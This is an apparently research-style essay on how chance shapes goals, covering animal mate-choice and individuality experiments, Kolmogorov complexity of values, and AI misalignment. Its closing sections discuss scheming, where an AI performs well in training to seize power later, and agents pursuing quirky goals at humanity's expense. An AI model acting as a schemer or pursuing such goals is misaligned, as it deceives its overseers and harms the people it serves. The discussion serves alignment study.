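In a 1982 field experiment on long-tailed widowbirds in Kenya, Malte Andersson tested whether females choose males by their tails. Breeding males have tails about half a metre long. Andersson cut some males' tails short and glued the pieces onto others, making those tails about 25 centimetres longer. In one control group he cut the feathers and glued them back, and in another he left them uncut. He then counted the new nests in each male's territory and found the most in the territories of males with lengthened tails. Males with shortened tails held their territories about as well as the others, so the difference seems to have come from female choice rather than fights between males.

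The females preferred tails longer than those the males naturally grow, but this doesn't show why. If long tails normally indicate good health, a female relying on tail length would also choose a weaker male whose tail had been lengthened with glued-on feathers.

Richard Prum, an ornithologist, argues that biologists should treat the Lande–Kirkpatrick model as the null model of mate choice, the explanation to reject before accepting a more elaborate one. The model requires only inherited variation in the ornament and the preference. The view that ornaments signal quality also requires that males with better ornaments provide some benefit, such as more parental care or healthier offspring. Prum worries that without a null model, biologists who find no benefit will assume they haven't looked for the right one.

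The dispute goes back to Darwin and Wallace. Darwin thought females had a sense of beauty, and *Coevolutionary aesthetics in human and biotic artworlds* credits him with the idea that ornament and preference advance together. Wallace held that attractive traits reveal vigour. Davis and Arnocky (2022), in *Darwin Versus Wallace*, say that evolutionary psychologists more often follow Wallace. They suggest that Prum's null model could help explain why studies of the link between attractive traits and supposed markers of quality give mixed results.

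There is good evidence for quality signals in some species. *A 150 years' celebration of Darwin's book on human evolution* cites Marion Petrie's work on the peacock's train as an indirect signal of genetic benefits. In a 1994 experiment, Petrie assigned peahens to males at random, so that choosy females couldn't bias the result. The chicks of males with more elaborate trains grew faster and survived better. This result counts against the null model for peacocks. Failing to find a benefit in another species is weaker evidence for the null model, because a small study can easily miss a small benefit.

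The model also depends on the preference not lowering female fitness. If choosy females spend more time searching or meet more predators, selection steadily reduces the preference, and the population moves along the line until the ornament disappears, unless some benefit offsets the loss. Selection against a 0.1% fitness loss would be weak compared with drift in a population of 100, but would usually eliminate the preference in a population of 10,000.

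A preference can be arbitrary in Prum's sense even if chance contributed nothing to its content. If females' eyes already responded strongly to long, moving shapes, every rerun of evolution might produce a preference for long tails, even though the tails revealed nothing about the males. Chance can also affect a preference for an honest signal. If a long tail and a red throat indicated health equally well, selection could favour paying attention to one of them, and drift could determine which.

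## Chance in brain development and the genome as a limit on values

Mutation, selection and drift shape behaviour through the genome, and the human genome would fit on a DVD. This suggests that human values can't be very complex.

### The genome argument

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* presents the argument as a thought experiment about a program that contains the human genome, the genomes of enough crops to feed a society, some basic biochemistry and facts about Earth's climate. With unlimited computing power, the program could simulate human societies and study them until it worked out what people value. The program's length is of the same order as the size of the genome, and it is an upper limit on the description length of human values.

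The post makes an exception for history and social context. The simulated people would have human values in general, but their languages and traditions would differ from ours.

The simulation would also need an absurd amount of computing power. The post therefore estimates separately how much an AI of roughly human ability would need to be told. The low estimate is about 10⁸ bytes, or some twenty long textbooks, which is roughly what a zookeeper needs to keep one species alive. The high estimate is 10¹² bytes, or a hundred large illustrated books on each of a hundred subjects. A comment on the post adds that an AI that already has a copy of the internet would need much less, which means K(values | internet) is much smaller than K(values).

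### How many bits a genome holds

DNA has four kinds of base, so each base takes 2 bits. The totals below come from Dynomight, in *How Much Information is in DNA?*

| What the figure covers | Bits | Megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the genome | 6.2 billion | 775 |
| Both copies | 12 billion | 1,500 |
| Both copies, compressed | 4.6 billion | 575 |
| Both copies, compressed with a reference genome | under 120 million | under 15 |

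The best compression programs shrink a single copy of the genome by about 25%. The figure in the third row is also based on the assumption that the second copy adds almost nothing to the compressed size, because the copies a person inherits from their two parents are nearly identical.

A reference genome is a stored file of the DNA that people share. Any two people's genomes are about 99.6% identical, so a program that has the file needs to record only the differences. The last row gives a conditional description length, K(genome | reference). It measures how one person differs from everyone else, so it is the wrong figure for values that all humans share.

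Much of the genome probably has no effect on the body or behaviour. Selection detectably maintains less than 15% of it (see the previous section). *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* uses a range of 10–15%, or 75 to 115 megabytes for one copy. Dynomight guesses that 2% to 25% of the DNA would be enough to produce a person who looks and behaves the same. The essay converts this to 480 million to 6 billion bits, but it counts the 2 bits per base twice. The corrected range is 240 million to 3 billion bits, or 30 to 375 megabytes. Some of that information builds the liver and the skeleton, so the part that shapes values must be smaller.

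### Experience and chance

The limit derived earlier for a training run also applies to a person. The genome, together with the cell that reads it, corresponds to the method. A lifetime of experience corresponds to the data, and the chance events of brain development correspond to the random bits:

K(one person's values) ≤ K(genome) + K(experience) + K(chance events) + c

The genome argument includes only the first term, which is reasonable for human values in general because the simulation describes the whole range of values that people might develop. Picking out one person's values from that range takes more bits. In the earlier theorem about averages, the genome limits K(P), the length of a description of the whole range, and experience and chance supply the entropy H(P).

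*Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* estimates that an American child hears up to 150 megabytes of language before the age of ten, which is more than the functional part of the genome. It puts the total for adult human intelligence at under 300 megabytes, explicitly leaving out randomness and any character traits that could differ without changing basic mental functioning. Those omissions make sense in an estimate of intelligence, but character traits would make up a large part of any description of someone's values.

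In a discussion of *mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, one participant raises a different objection, that an organism can be more complex than its DNA, just as a computer-generated game world can be more complex than its seed. Another replies that generating a world can't create useful design information from nothing. If a useful arrangement takes 100 bits to specify, someone would have to try about 2^100 seeds to find it. This argument is close to Levin's result about random bits and, like that result, still allows chance events in development to add detail that serves no purpose, such as an arbitrary preference.

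### Simple rewards and complex values

The genome also has to specify the innate reward system, the brain circuits that make food pleasant and injury painful. These circuits might take only a few thousand lines of code to describe. Some people who work on AI alignment infer that human values are fairly simple too, which would make them easier for an AI to learn. If values varied along a few dimensions instead of a thousand, an AI could learn them from about 200 times fewer examples of behaviour, by one estimate.

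Critics answer that a short reward function doesn't limit how complex the values a brain learns from it can be, because learning also draws on experience. The CoinRun agents, for example, had a one-line reward but learned to run to the right because of where the coin was in training. The critics still expect learned values to lean toward simplicity, because they expect any effective learning process to have a simplicity bias, whether or not the genome is small.

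Emergent misalignment, the broad change in a language model after fine-tuning on insecure code, is another argument that values are simple. A single direction in the model's internal activity seems to control much of this change. If changing one number can move a model between good and evil, goodness may be simple.

The objection is that the number has meaning only in combination with the rest of the model. A model may also have a single direction for elephants, but an alien who had never heard of elephants could not learn what they are from a single number. K(goodness | the rest of the model) can therefore be tiny while K(goodness) is large. Defenders of simple values reply that the model's whole concept of goodness still has to fit in its weights, along with everything else it knows. For a model with eight billion weights of 8 bits each, the concept must take up less than 8 gigabytes, a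 limit that is still larger than the human genome.

### Flies that turn left

Biologists' counterpart to retraining with a new seed is to rear nearly identical animals alike and see what still varies.

In *Neuronal control of locomotor handedness in Drosophila*, Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort (2015) tested hundreds of fruit flies at a time for a preference for turning left or right. Even within an inbred line, some flies mostly turned left and others mostly right. Each fly kept its bias for life, but mating two left-biased flies did not produce left-biased offspring.

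The usual test is a Y-shaped maze, where a fly must turn left or right each time it crosses the centre. *Precise Quantification of Behavioral Individuality From 80 Million Decisions Across 183,000 Flies* (de Bivort, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) combined more than a decade of these tests, covering 183,496 flies that made an average of 435 turns each. If every turn were a fair coin flip, the share of right turns would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points across flies. In most strains it was between 10 and 20 points.

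However, individual flies' turning preferences shifted over hours and days in a study that tracked 252 flies continuously for up to 30 days. Chance events after development may therefore also contribute to these preferences.

### Odours and stripes

A preference for an odour is closer to a goal than a habit of turning left is. In *Idiosyncratic neural coding and neuromodulation of olfactory individuality in Drosophila*, Honegger, Smith and colleagues put inbred female flies in narrow corridors with a different unpleasant odour in each half. They measured each fly's preference as the share of three minutes it spent in one half. The measured preferences varied more than they would have if all the flies shared one underlying preference.

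When the flies took the test again, their two scores correlated at 0.23 after ten minutes, 0.35 after a day and 0.24 after four days. The correlation was no higher after ten minutes than after four days, so it is probably weak because the test is short and noisy, not because the flies' preferences fade. Honegger and colleagues also attribute the weak correlation to the test, since flies respond to the odours for only about three minutes before they get used to them.

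A follow-up, *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* (Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues, 2025), found that tiny differences in the connections between smell-sensing neurons and the next neurons in the chain predicted which odour a fly preferred.

Another experiment came closer to showing cause and effect. Each fly walked on a platform surrounded by water, with a black stripe on either side that it couldn't reach. Flies walk back and forth between the stripes, some in a nearly straight line and others along a wide, meandering path. The width of a fly's path was very stable from day to day (correlations of 0.74 to 0.77). To test for inheritance, the researchers mated the three pairs with the straightest paths and the three pairs with the widest. The two sets of offspring didn't differ.

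The researchers then examined a group of visual neurons in 103 flies. As the brain develops, each of these neurons connects to one of two areas. The process is partly random, with about a quarter of the neurons connecting to the first area and the rest to the second. Flies with more left-right asymmetry in this wiring walked straighter, with a correlation of −0.67 between asymmetry and path width. The correlation disappeared when the researchers silenced the neurons. Blocking one eye, which makes a fly's vision asymmetric, also made flies walk straighter.

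We can estimate how much of this randomness affects the path. Each three-to-one choice carries 0.81 bits, so forty independent neurons would produce about 32 bits. The true figure is lower because the neurons influence one another as they grow. If asymmetry and path width follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.67 means that knowing the asymmetry gives about 0.43 bits of information about the path. Most of the random bits in the wiring therefore seem to make no difference to this behaviour, as with most of the random bits in a neural network's initial weights.

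Development can also limit the damage from an accident. *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila* describes images of more than 6,000 fly brains, a few of which had unusual wiring. In one, a neuron had crossed to the wrong side of the brain but still connected to the correct area there.

### Genes that control the amount of chance

Honegger and colleagues changed how much the flies' odour preferences varied. A drug that blocks serotonin production narrowed the range, and a chemical that the body turns into dopamine widened it. A mutation in a dopamine receptor also narrowed the range, so genes can affect how much chance matters.

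Selection might even favour some randomness. If conditions are unpredictable, a mother whose offspring have varied preferences is more likely to have some that survive. Biologists call this bet-hedging. De Bivort and colleagues consider the theory strong but say there is limited evidence that it explains animal behaviour. If the theory is right, selection determines how much preferences vary, but the preference each animal gets is a matter of chance.

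### Clonal fish

Amazon mollies are all-female fish that give birth to clones of themselves. They provide no parental care, so researchers can separate the young at birth. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, raised 31 of them alone from birth. Another 31 spent their first week in a group of four, and 32 spent their first four weeks in a group of that size.

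At seven weeks, each fish swam alone in a round tank on four different days, and the researchers measured how far it swam in five minutes. Among the fish raised alone, lasting differences between individuals accounted for roughly 30% of the variation. Time spent in a group didn't increase the differences. The clones varied about as much as genetically diverse fish of a parent species had in similar tests.

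Bierbach and colleagues point out that no two fish had exactly the same experience. Water passed between the compartments, so each fish may have smelled different neighbours, and small differences in temperature or food could have grown over time. The clones might also have differed in chemical marks that affect how genes work.

In 2026, *Born This Way* tested whether stress would change these differences. It followed 107 clones from birth for four weeks, half of them in water that smelled of a predator. Those fish swam more slowly and stayed closer to a refuge, but they differed from one another as much as the fish in ordinary water did.

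The mother mattered a great deal for one behaviour and hardly at all for the other:

| Source of variation | Swimming speed | Time near the refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the mother | 66% | 2% |
| Lasting differences between offspring of the same mother | 6% | 27% |

The time a fish spent near the refuge is therefore better evidence for developmental chance than its speed. This also weakens the 2017 result somewhat, because the distance a fish swims in five minutes is a measure of speed. Bierbach and colleagues found no clear effect of the mother, but they used only seven mothers, all sisters from one brood. The mothers in the 2026 study were clones too, so the differences between them may also have arisen by chance. The mothers did not simply pass on their own habits, since a mother's behaviour didn't predict her offspring's.

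Differences between clones can also affect reproduction. Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, counted 2,522 offspring from 152 broods over 280 days. Some fish consistently had larger broods than others, and some consistently had larger offspring.

### Mice in one enclosure

*Emergence of individuality in genetically identical mice* (Freund and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which chance events could build on one another. Forty inbred female mice lived together for three months in a five-level enclosure with tubes, nesting boxes and toys. According to National Geographic, antennas throughout the enclosure detected a radio tag in each mouse's neck. The researchers used these records to calculate each mouse's "roaming entropy", which is zero for a mouse that stays in one place and highest for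 one that divides its time equally among all places.

The mice became less alike as they aged. Those that roamed more widely also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* reports that roaming explained 20% of the variation in new neurons, but that it is still unclear whether the neurons help cause the differences in behaviour.

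This experiment doesn't separate developmental chance from the effects of experience. A mouse that explored more had different experiences, which could then change how much it explored, much as early random actions affect later ones in reinforcement learning. Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018), *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, found that an enclosure of this kind increased the differences between 40 inbred mice in some traits, compared with 40 mice in standard cages.

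Early care may also contribute. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* (2026) found that, even among inbred mice, differences in how mothers cared for their pups correlated with differences in the pups' behaviour.

### The size of these effects

We can compare these animals with the maze agents by converting the results into bits. Suppose a share R of the variation in test results comes from lasting differences between individuals, and the rest is noise in the test. If both follow bell curves, one test reveals

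½ log₂(1 / (1 − R)) bits

about an animal's lasting trait. The correlation between two tests of the same animals gives an estimate of R.

| Animals | Measure | R | Bits per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbred flies | Time in one of two odours | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Flies between two stripes | Width of path | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Clonal fish | Distance swum | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Additional tests reveal more, and the four swims together give roughly 0.7 bits of information about each fish. This is similar to the one bit in the maze agents' choice between red and green.

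An animal has many traits, so the total could be much larger. *The structure of behavioral variation within a genotype* measured hundreds of inbred flies in hundreds of ways and found that most traits varied independently. If fifty independent traits each contributed one bit, chance would supply fifty bits about an individual fly, still far fewer than the hundreds of millions of bits in a genome.

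In all these experiments, chance changed where an animal fell on a scale that its species already had. Every fly could smell both odours and turn both ways, and every fish could swim or hide. A path's width or a fish's speed may reflect how an animal acts rather than what it wants, so the odour preferences are the best evidence about goals.

None of the experiments shows chance giving an animal a large new goal, but they weren't designed to find one. A test with two odours can only reveal a preference between those two. The Y-maze data are the best place to look for rare extremes because they cover so many flies. Almost all the flies fell under a single broad peak centred near 50% right turns. Small peaks at the two ends represented flies that turned almost entirely one way, but most of those flies had made fewer than 50 turns.

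## Whether random content belongs to the goal

Two agents can have the same number of bits set by chance but differ in whether those bits affect what they want. For example, a string collector might try to make as many copies as possible of one particular string of 1,000 random bits, while a paperclip maker tries to make as many paperclips as possible. In each of 1,000 recurring situations, the paperclip maker has two equally good ways to proceed, such as lifting the wire with its left or right gripper. During its construction, a coin flip for each situation determined which one it always uses.

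A complete description of either agent takes about 1,000 bits more than a description of its general type, but only the string collector wants something idiosyncratic. The paperclip maker's goal is ordinary, and its extra bits describe 1,000 arbitrary habits.

### Structure and noise

In 1974 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed dividing the information in an object into two parts. The first is a model that captures the object's regularities, and the second picks out the object from everything else that fits the model. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a string with a 0 in every odd position and random bits in the even ones. If the string has 2,000 bits, the model is the short rule that every odd position holds a 0, and the second part is the 1,000 random bits.

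The sophistication of an object is the length of the shortest model that allows a two-part description as short as the shortest possible description of any kind. A typical random string has a sophistication of about zero, because the model "any string of this length" allows such a description.

For the string collector, the model is "an agent that copies some 1,000-bit string", and a further 1,000 bits specify which string. For the paperclip maker, the model is "an agent that makes paperclips and has one of two habits in each of these situations", and a further 1,000 bits specify which habits. In both cases the random constants add 1,000 bits to the total length and almost nothing to the structure.

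Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, make this exact by using finite sets as models. If a set S contains x, we can describe x by describing S and then giving x's place in a list of the members, so

K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂|S| + c

where |S| is the number of members. Kolmogorov's structure function is

h_x(α) = the smallest log₂|S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α

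This is the number of bits needed to pick out x once we have the best model of at most α bits. Up to a constant, it is at least K(x) − α. The smallest α at which it reaches that limit is the amount of structure in x.

Suppose the general design of the string collector takes 300 bits, so that the whole agent takes 1,300. Ignoring small terms, the structure function looks like this:

| Model size α | Best model | h_x(α) |
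|---|---|---|
| Under 300 | A set that also includes many unrelated agents | More than 1,300 − α |
| 300 | All collectors of some 1,000-bit string | 1,000 |
| 800 | Collectors whose string begins with the right 500 bits | 500 |
| 1,300 | This agent alone | 0 |

A model longer than 300 bits only copies noise out of the second part, which statisticians call overfitting. The table would be the same for a paperclip maker with a 300-bit design.

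Vitányi, in *Meaningful Information*, defines sophistication with programs instead of sets. Up to a constant,

soph(x) = the smallest K(f) for which K(f) + l_x(f) = K(x)

Here f is a program that eventually gives an output for every input, and l_x(f) is the length of the shortest input that makes it output x. If f did not have to finish on every input, a universal computer could serve as the model for every object. The input would then contain all the information, and every object would have a sophistication of about zero.

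Some strings are nearly all structure. Vitányi proves that for every length n there is a string with a sophistication of at least about n − log₂ n − 2 log₂ log₂ n, which is about 1,283 bits for n = 1,300. Coin flips almost never produce such a string, and it's hard to identify one any other way. Finzi and colleagues point out that a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's implies that a formal system can't prove that any particular string has a sophistication above a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand bits. So nobody can prove, for example, that human values contain a million bits of structure in this sense.

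Sophistication also ignores computing time, so it treats everything AlphaZero learned as simple, because a short program could repeat the training. Epiplexity avoids this by considering only programs P that run within a time limit. For a random source X, it is the length of the P that minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

where P(X) is the probability that P assigns to the outcome. For 1,000 fair coin flips, this length is at most a small constant, so a time limit doesn't turn the collector's string into structure.

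Neither measure shows which agent has the random bits in its goal. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe sending a picture of rain through a narrow channel by transmitting only that it shows rain and letting the receiver place the drops at random. This works because one typical picture of rain is as good as another. The paperclip maker's habits are like the raindrops, since different habits would produce just as many paperclips. But copies of a different random string would be worthless to the string collector, which cares only about bits that the description counts as noise.

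### Goal or flawed pursuit

The two examples stipulate which bits belong to the goal. Someone who only observes the paperclip maker could conclude that it wants to use a particular gripper, left or right, in each of the 1,000 situations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out this conclusion.

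They describe an agent as a planner p and a reward function R. The planner turns the reward function into a policy π, so p(R) = π, and it contains all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, at least three odd pairs fit:

- The planner ignores the reward function and always follows π, and the reward is always zero. This agent wants nothing.
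- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. This agent wants to do exactly what it does.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is the negative of the one above. This agent gets everything wrong.

The argument about simplicity then goes as follows:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour determines π, because we can run the planner on the reward function. Its description therefore can't be shorter than K(π) by more than a constant.
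2. A short program can build each of the three odd pairs from π, so their descriptions are at most a constant longer than K(π).
3. The odd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit, whatever the agent really wants.

A similar trick reverses any goal R. If −p is the planner that does with R what p does with −R, then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so an agent that pursues R behaves exactly like one that wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. The two descriptions differ in length by only a few bits.

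The same reasoning applies to random content. The paperclip maker's 1,000 random bits are part of its policy, so they have to appear in the planner or the reward function. Moving them from one to the other leaves the total length about the same, so we can't tell from the total where they belong.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is probably longer than the odd ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. Most of us would call this a bias rather than say that people with high numbers value chocolate more. But a full account of the bias would have to explain its exact size, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is mostly qualitative and state its conclusion as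 a conjecture.

### Replies to the argument

Critics think the conjecture is the weak point. A reasonable pair of planner and goal may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, if the policy really came from a planner working on a goal. The odd pairs would then be slightly longer, because each would have to contain the reasonable pair to produce the policy.

The defence is that a reasonable pair also determines how biased the agent is in every situation. If no simple rule can derive the bias from the policy, the pair must contain more information than the policy and so be longer. Nobody has found such a rule, but this is only weak evidence that none exists.

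Critics also object that the argument would apply equally to physics. We could put the entire history of the universe into its initial conditions and adopt laws that do nothing, but physicists don't take this as a reason to distrust simplicity. Defenders answer that physicists mainly want to predict events, whereas an observer who knows an agent's whole policy can already predict everything the agent does without splitting the policy into a goal and a planner. Critics reply that physicists also need the split between laws and initial conditions to work out what would have happened if things had started differently.

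The reversed goal is harder to dismiss, because a strict preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee the right goal. If the reversed pair took ten extra bits, that preference would favour the original by about a thousand to one. But reversing a pair twice gives back the original, so either could be the shorter one, depending on the programming language.

More evidence doesn't clearly help either. Speech is also behaviour, so we need some assumption about when people are sincere and right about themselves, even for statements that seem to separate their goals from their mistakes, such as "if I were more rational, I'd be exercising". In a discussion of Armstrong's work on learning preferences, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless we also had a function that took the brain model and returned the person's beliefs,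 preferences and biases.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

### Whether a random utility function describes an agent

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent prefers it. As AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* explains, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Even a creature that only twitches does so, since we can invent a function that gives the highest value to exactly those twitches. If that counts as a goal, every random event in an agent's behaviour is part of its goal.

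Some participants in the forum debate use description length to exclude such cases. The invented function takes about 1,000 bits to describe after 1,000 random twitches of two kinds, and about a million bits after a million twitches. The string collector's utility function stays at about 1,300 bits however long the collector works. *Goals and short descriptions* makes the same comparison between a goal and a lookup table, which lists an action for every observation and so has to grow when a maze gets larger, while the goal "reach the exit" stays the same length.

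Partly random agents are more disputed. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions 10,000 times and picks at random 5% of the time. It will take the worse action in about 2.5% of cases, and listing those cases takes about 1,700 bits. One side says that any simple utility function will therefore eventually conflict with the agent's behaviour. The other side would describe the agent as maximising a simple function, except that 5% of its actions are random. This is the better description, because the 1,700 bits of past accidents wouldn't help predict the next choice. It is also a two-part description, with the list of accidents as the noise.

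*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a measure called telos, roughly the complexity of an agent's behaviour minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that explains it. A paperclip maximiser is supposed to score very high because its behaviour is complex and its goal is simple, while a pocket calculator scores low because stating its "goal" takes as long as describing what it does.

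But the measure doesn't work well if complexity means ordinary description length. With unlimited computing time, a short program that searches for the plan with the most paperclips can reproduce the maximiser's behaviour, so the difference almost disappears. A commenter on *Goals and short descriptions* gives the example of a chess program with a 100-byte test for checkmate, 50,000 bytes of training code and a billion-byte trained network. The training code can serve as a short description of the program's behaviour only if there is time to repeat the training, so a version of telos with a time limit would separate goals from habits better.

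### Tests for a quirk

Practical tests can help with the split, though anyone who relies on them is making a normative assumption about what a goal is.

One test of whether random content belongs to a goal is whether it appears consistently across situations. Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly, one by searching through possible moves and one by following a lookup table. If the rules for winning change, the searching program still wins and the other doesn't. A quirk that appears only in the situation where it arose is more like an entry in the table. In the maze experiments, agents' choices between objects nearly fit a ranking, which is some evidence of real preferences. Consistency isn't enough, though, because a fly can always turn left without having a goal of turning left.

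A stricter test is whether the agent finds new means when the usual ones fail. If the paperclip maker's left gripper jams and it switches to the right one, using the left gripper was only a habit. If it stops making paperclips to repair the left gripper, using that gripper has become one of its goals. In the comments on *Goals and short descriptions*, the author agrees that an agent that always takes the same action isn't goal-directed, mainly because it does nothing to ensure it can still take that action if something goes wrong.

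This test can also distinguish agents whose behaviour looks equally random. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match. A good player chooses at random, so its moves look like those of an agent that twitches. But if the opponent's payoffs change, the good player may have to show heads more often, while the twitching agent will carry on as before.

Another test is whether an agent would correct the quirk after learning about it. People who learn that their social security number affected an offer might want to revise the offer, which would suggest that the effect was a mistake. But reflection doesn't always give a stable answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. They also cite evidence that question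 order can affect what people say they value.

For an AI, further training can serve the same purpose as reflection. If training that rewards paperclips removes a habit, the habit probably interfered with making paperclips. But the paperclip maker's 1,000 habits don't reduce its output, so more training of the same kind would leave them in place even though they aren't part of its goal. Rewarding the opposite habit would be more informative, because it would show whether the agent gives up paperclips to avoid the change.

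## Whether random goal content makes misalignment worse

If an accident of training becomes part of an AI's goal, so that the AI will give up other things for it, the harm depends on which part of the goal changed and how hard the AI pursues the goal.

### Small errors and strong optimisation

Yudkowsky argues that human value is fragile. Suppose an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, and mutations corrupt 50 of them. An AI with the other 950 bytes right may create none of the value instead of 95% of it. The corrupted bytes might, for example, have contained the requirement that somebody is conscious to experience the happiness.

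Yudkowsky also worries that training data could leave 50 of the bytes ambiguous, so that chance could affect how they are set. If a coin flip set each of those 400 bits, all of them would come out right in about one run in 10^120. Simplicity bias would probably settle many of them the same way in every run, though not necessarily the right way. The argument also doesn't establish how common fatal errors are, since a different 50 bytes might hold details that people would hardly mind losing.

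Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when pursuing an incomplete goal becomes disastrous. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot maximises a proxy for what people want that leaves out at least one of these attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could still lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise one in its proxy.

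The loss can be arbitrarily large if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for people, and if an attribute left out of the reward can fall low enough. For example, people may care about a content recommendation system's advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, while its designers reward only revenue and engagement. Total utility rises at first, then falls as the system sacrifices diversity and well-being.

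A random quirk meets these conditions only if it removes something from the goal. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources among four things, and people value each thing at the logarithm of its share. The best division is 25 units each. The AI gives full weight to three of the things, but chance has altered its weight for the fourth. The last column shows how many units, divided evenly, people would value as much as the AI's division.

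| Weight on the fourth thing | Units it receives | Equivalent budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 99.9 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 73 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 42 |
| 0 | The lowest possible amount | Close to 0 if that amount is close to 0 |

Moderate noise in the weights does almost no harm here, but deleting an attribute can destroy nearly everything.

A quirk can also add a goal that people don't share, a case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't cover. Suppose an AI shares people's values exactly, except that it also gains 0.1 units of utility from every unit spent on yellow gems. It funds each of the four things people value until one more unit there would add only 0.1 units of utility, which happens at ten units. With a budget of 100, it spends 40 on those things and 60 on gems. With a budget of a million, it still spends only 40 on them and the remaining 999,960 on gems. As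 a system became more powerful, this quirk would take a growing share of its resources, until it took nearly all of them.

Where a reward error falls can matter more than how large it is. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that passes through an intermediate state on the way to its real goal. The goal gives a large reward M, but reaching it also means spending a very long time in an ordinary state, which lowers the agent's average reward. If staying at the intermediate state gives a reward of even M/20, the agent gets a higher average reward by never leaving. This error comes from systematically confusing means with ends, but random noise that put the same reward on that state would have the same effect.

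Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much a very capable agent's reward function has to contain about what people want. They consider a fixed reward function that judges only outcomes. Let r* be what people want and r̂ the agent's reward function. Avoiding catastrophe requires

I(r* : r̂) ≥ D / p

Here p is the greatest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins. One coin's probability of heads is the lowest safe level of performance, and the other's is slightly above the performance expected from an agent with an unrelated reward function. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward function must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about what people want.

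In Marklund and colleagues' model, random habits are safe but a random goal is not. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises the output of an untrained network might rearrange the whole world to suit an arbitrary goal.

The catastrophe comes from missing information about what people want. Random bits almost never supply this information, by Levin's theorem, and removing them doesn't supply it either. The figure of millions of bits may be too high, because the proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, or at least about those outside its group. Marklund and colleagues doubt that better generalisation would solve the problem, but they leave a full treatment to later work.

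### Chance in counting arguments

A different argument concerns how many bad goals there are. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) examines whether an AI might scheme, meaning that it performs well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith put the probability at about 25% for a goal-directed AI that is somewhat above human level, trained by standard methods and aware of its situation.

Carlsmith says a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers depends on some version of a counting argument. An AI that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because each of these goals gives it a reason to behave well until it has power. Many more goals are therefore compatible with scheming. If training picked uniformly at random from all the goals that earn high reward, it would almost always pick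 a schemer.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on this strict version, because training may favour some kinds of goal over others. Even if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a diner who prefers Mexican food may still go to the Mexican one. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, and each training step can halve the number of remaining candidates. A hundred steps would then be enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many routes to scheming make it a serious possibility but don't determine how likely it is.

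Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions. They show that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalise. For example, almost all the functions that fit 992 four-digit addition problems fail on the rest, but networks trained on those problems still learn to add. In another experiment they cite, researchers trained networks to fit the training data but do no better than chance on new data. These networks are close to the ones that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

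These examples show that training doesn't draw uniformly from everything that fits the training data. They are weaker evidence about scheming, because a network that fails at addition gives wrong answers on any ordinary test, while a schemer would do well on tests.

Counting also requires a choice of what to count. *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle. A commenter replies that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of counting. The author answers that most DNA sequences able to produce an animal as clever as a mouse probably wouldn't give it legs,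 but evolution produces legs reliably.

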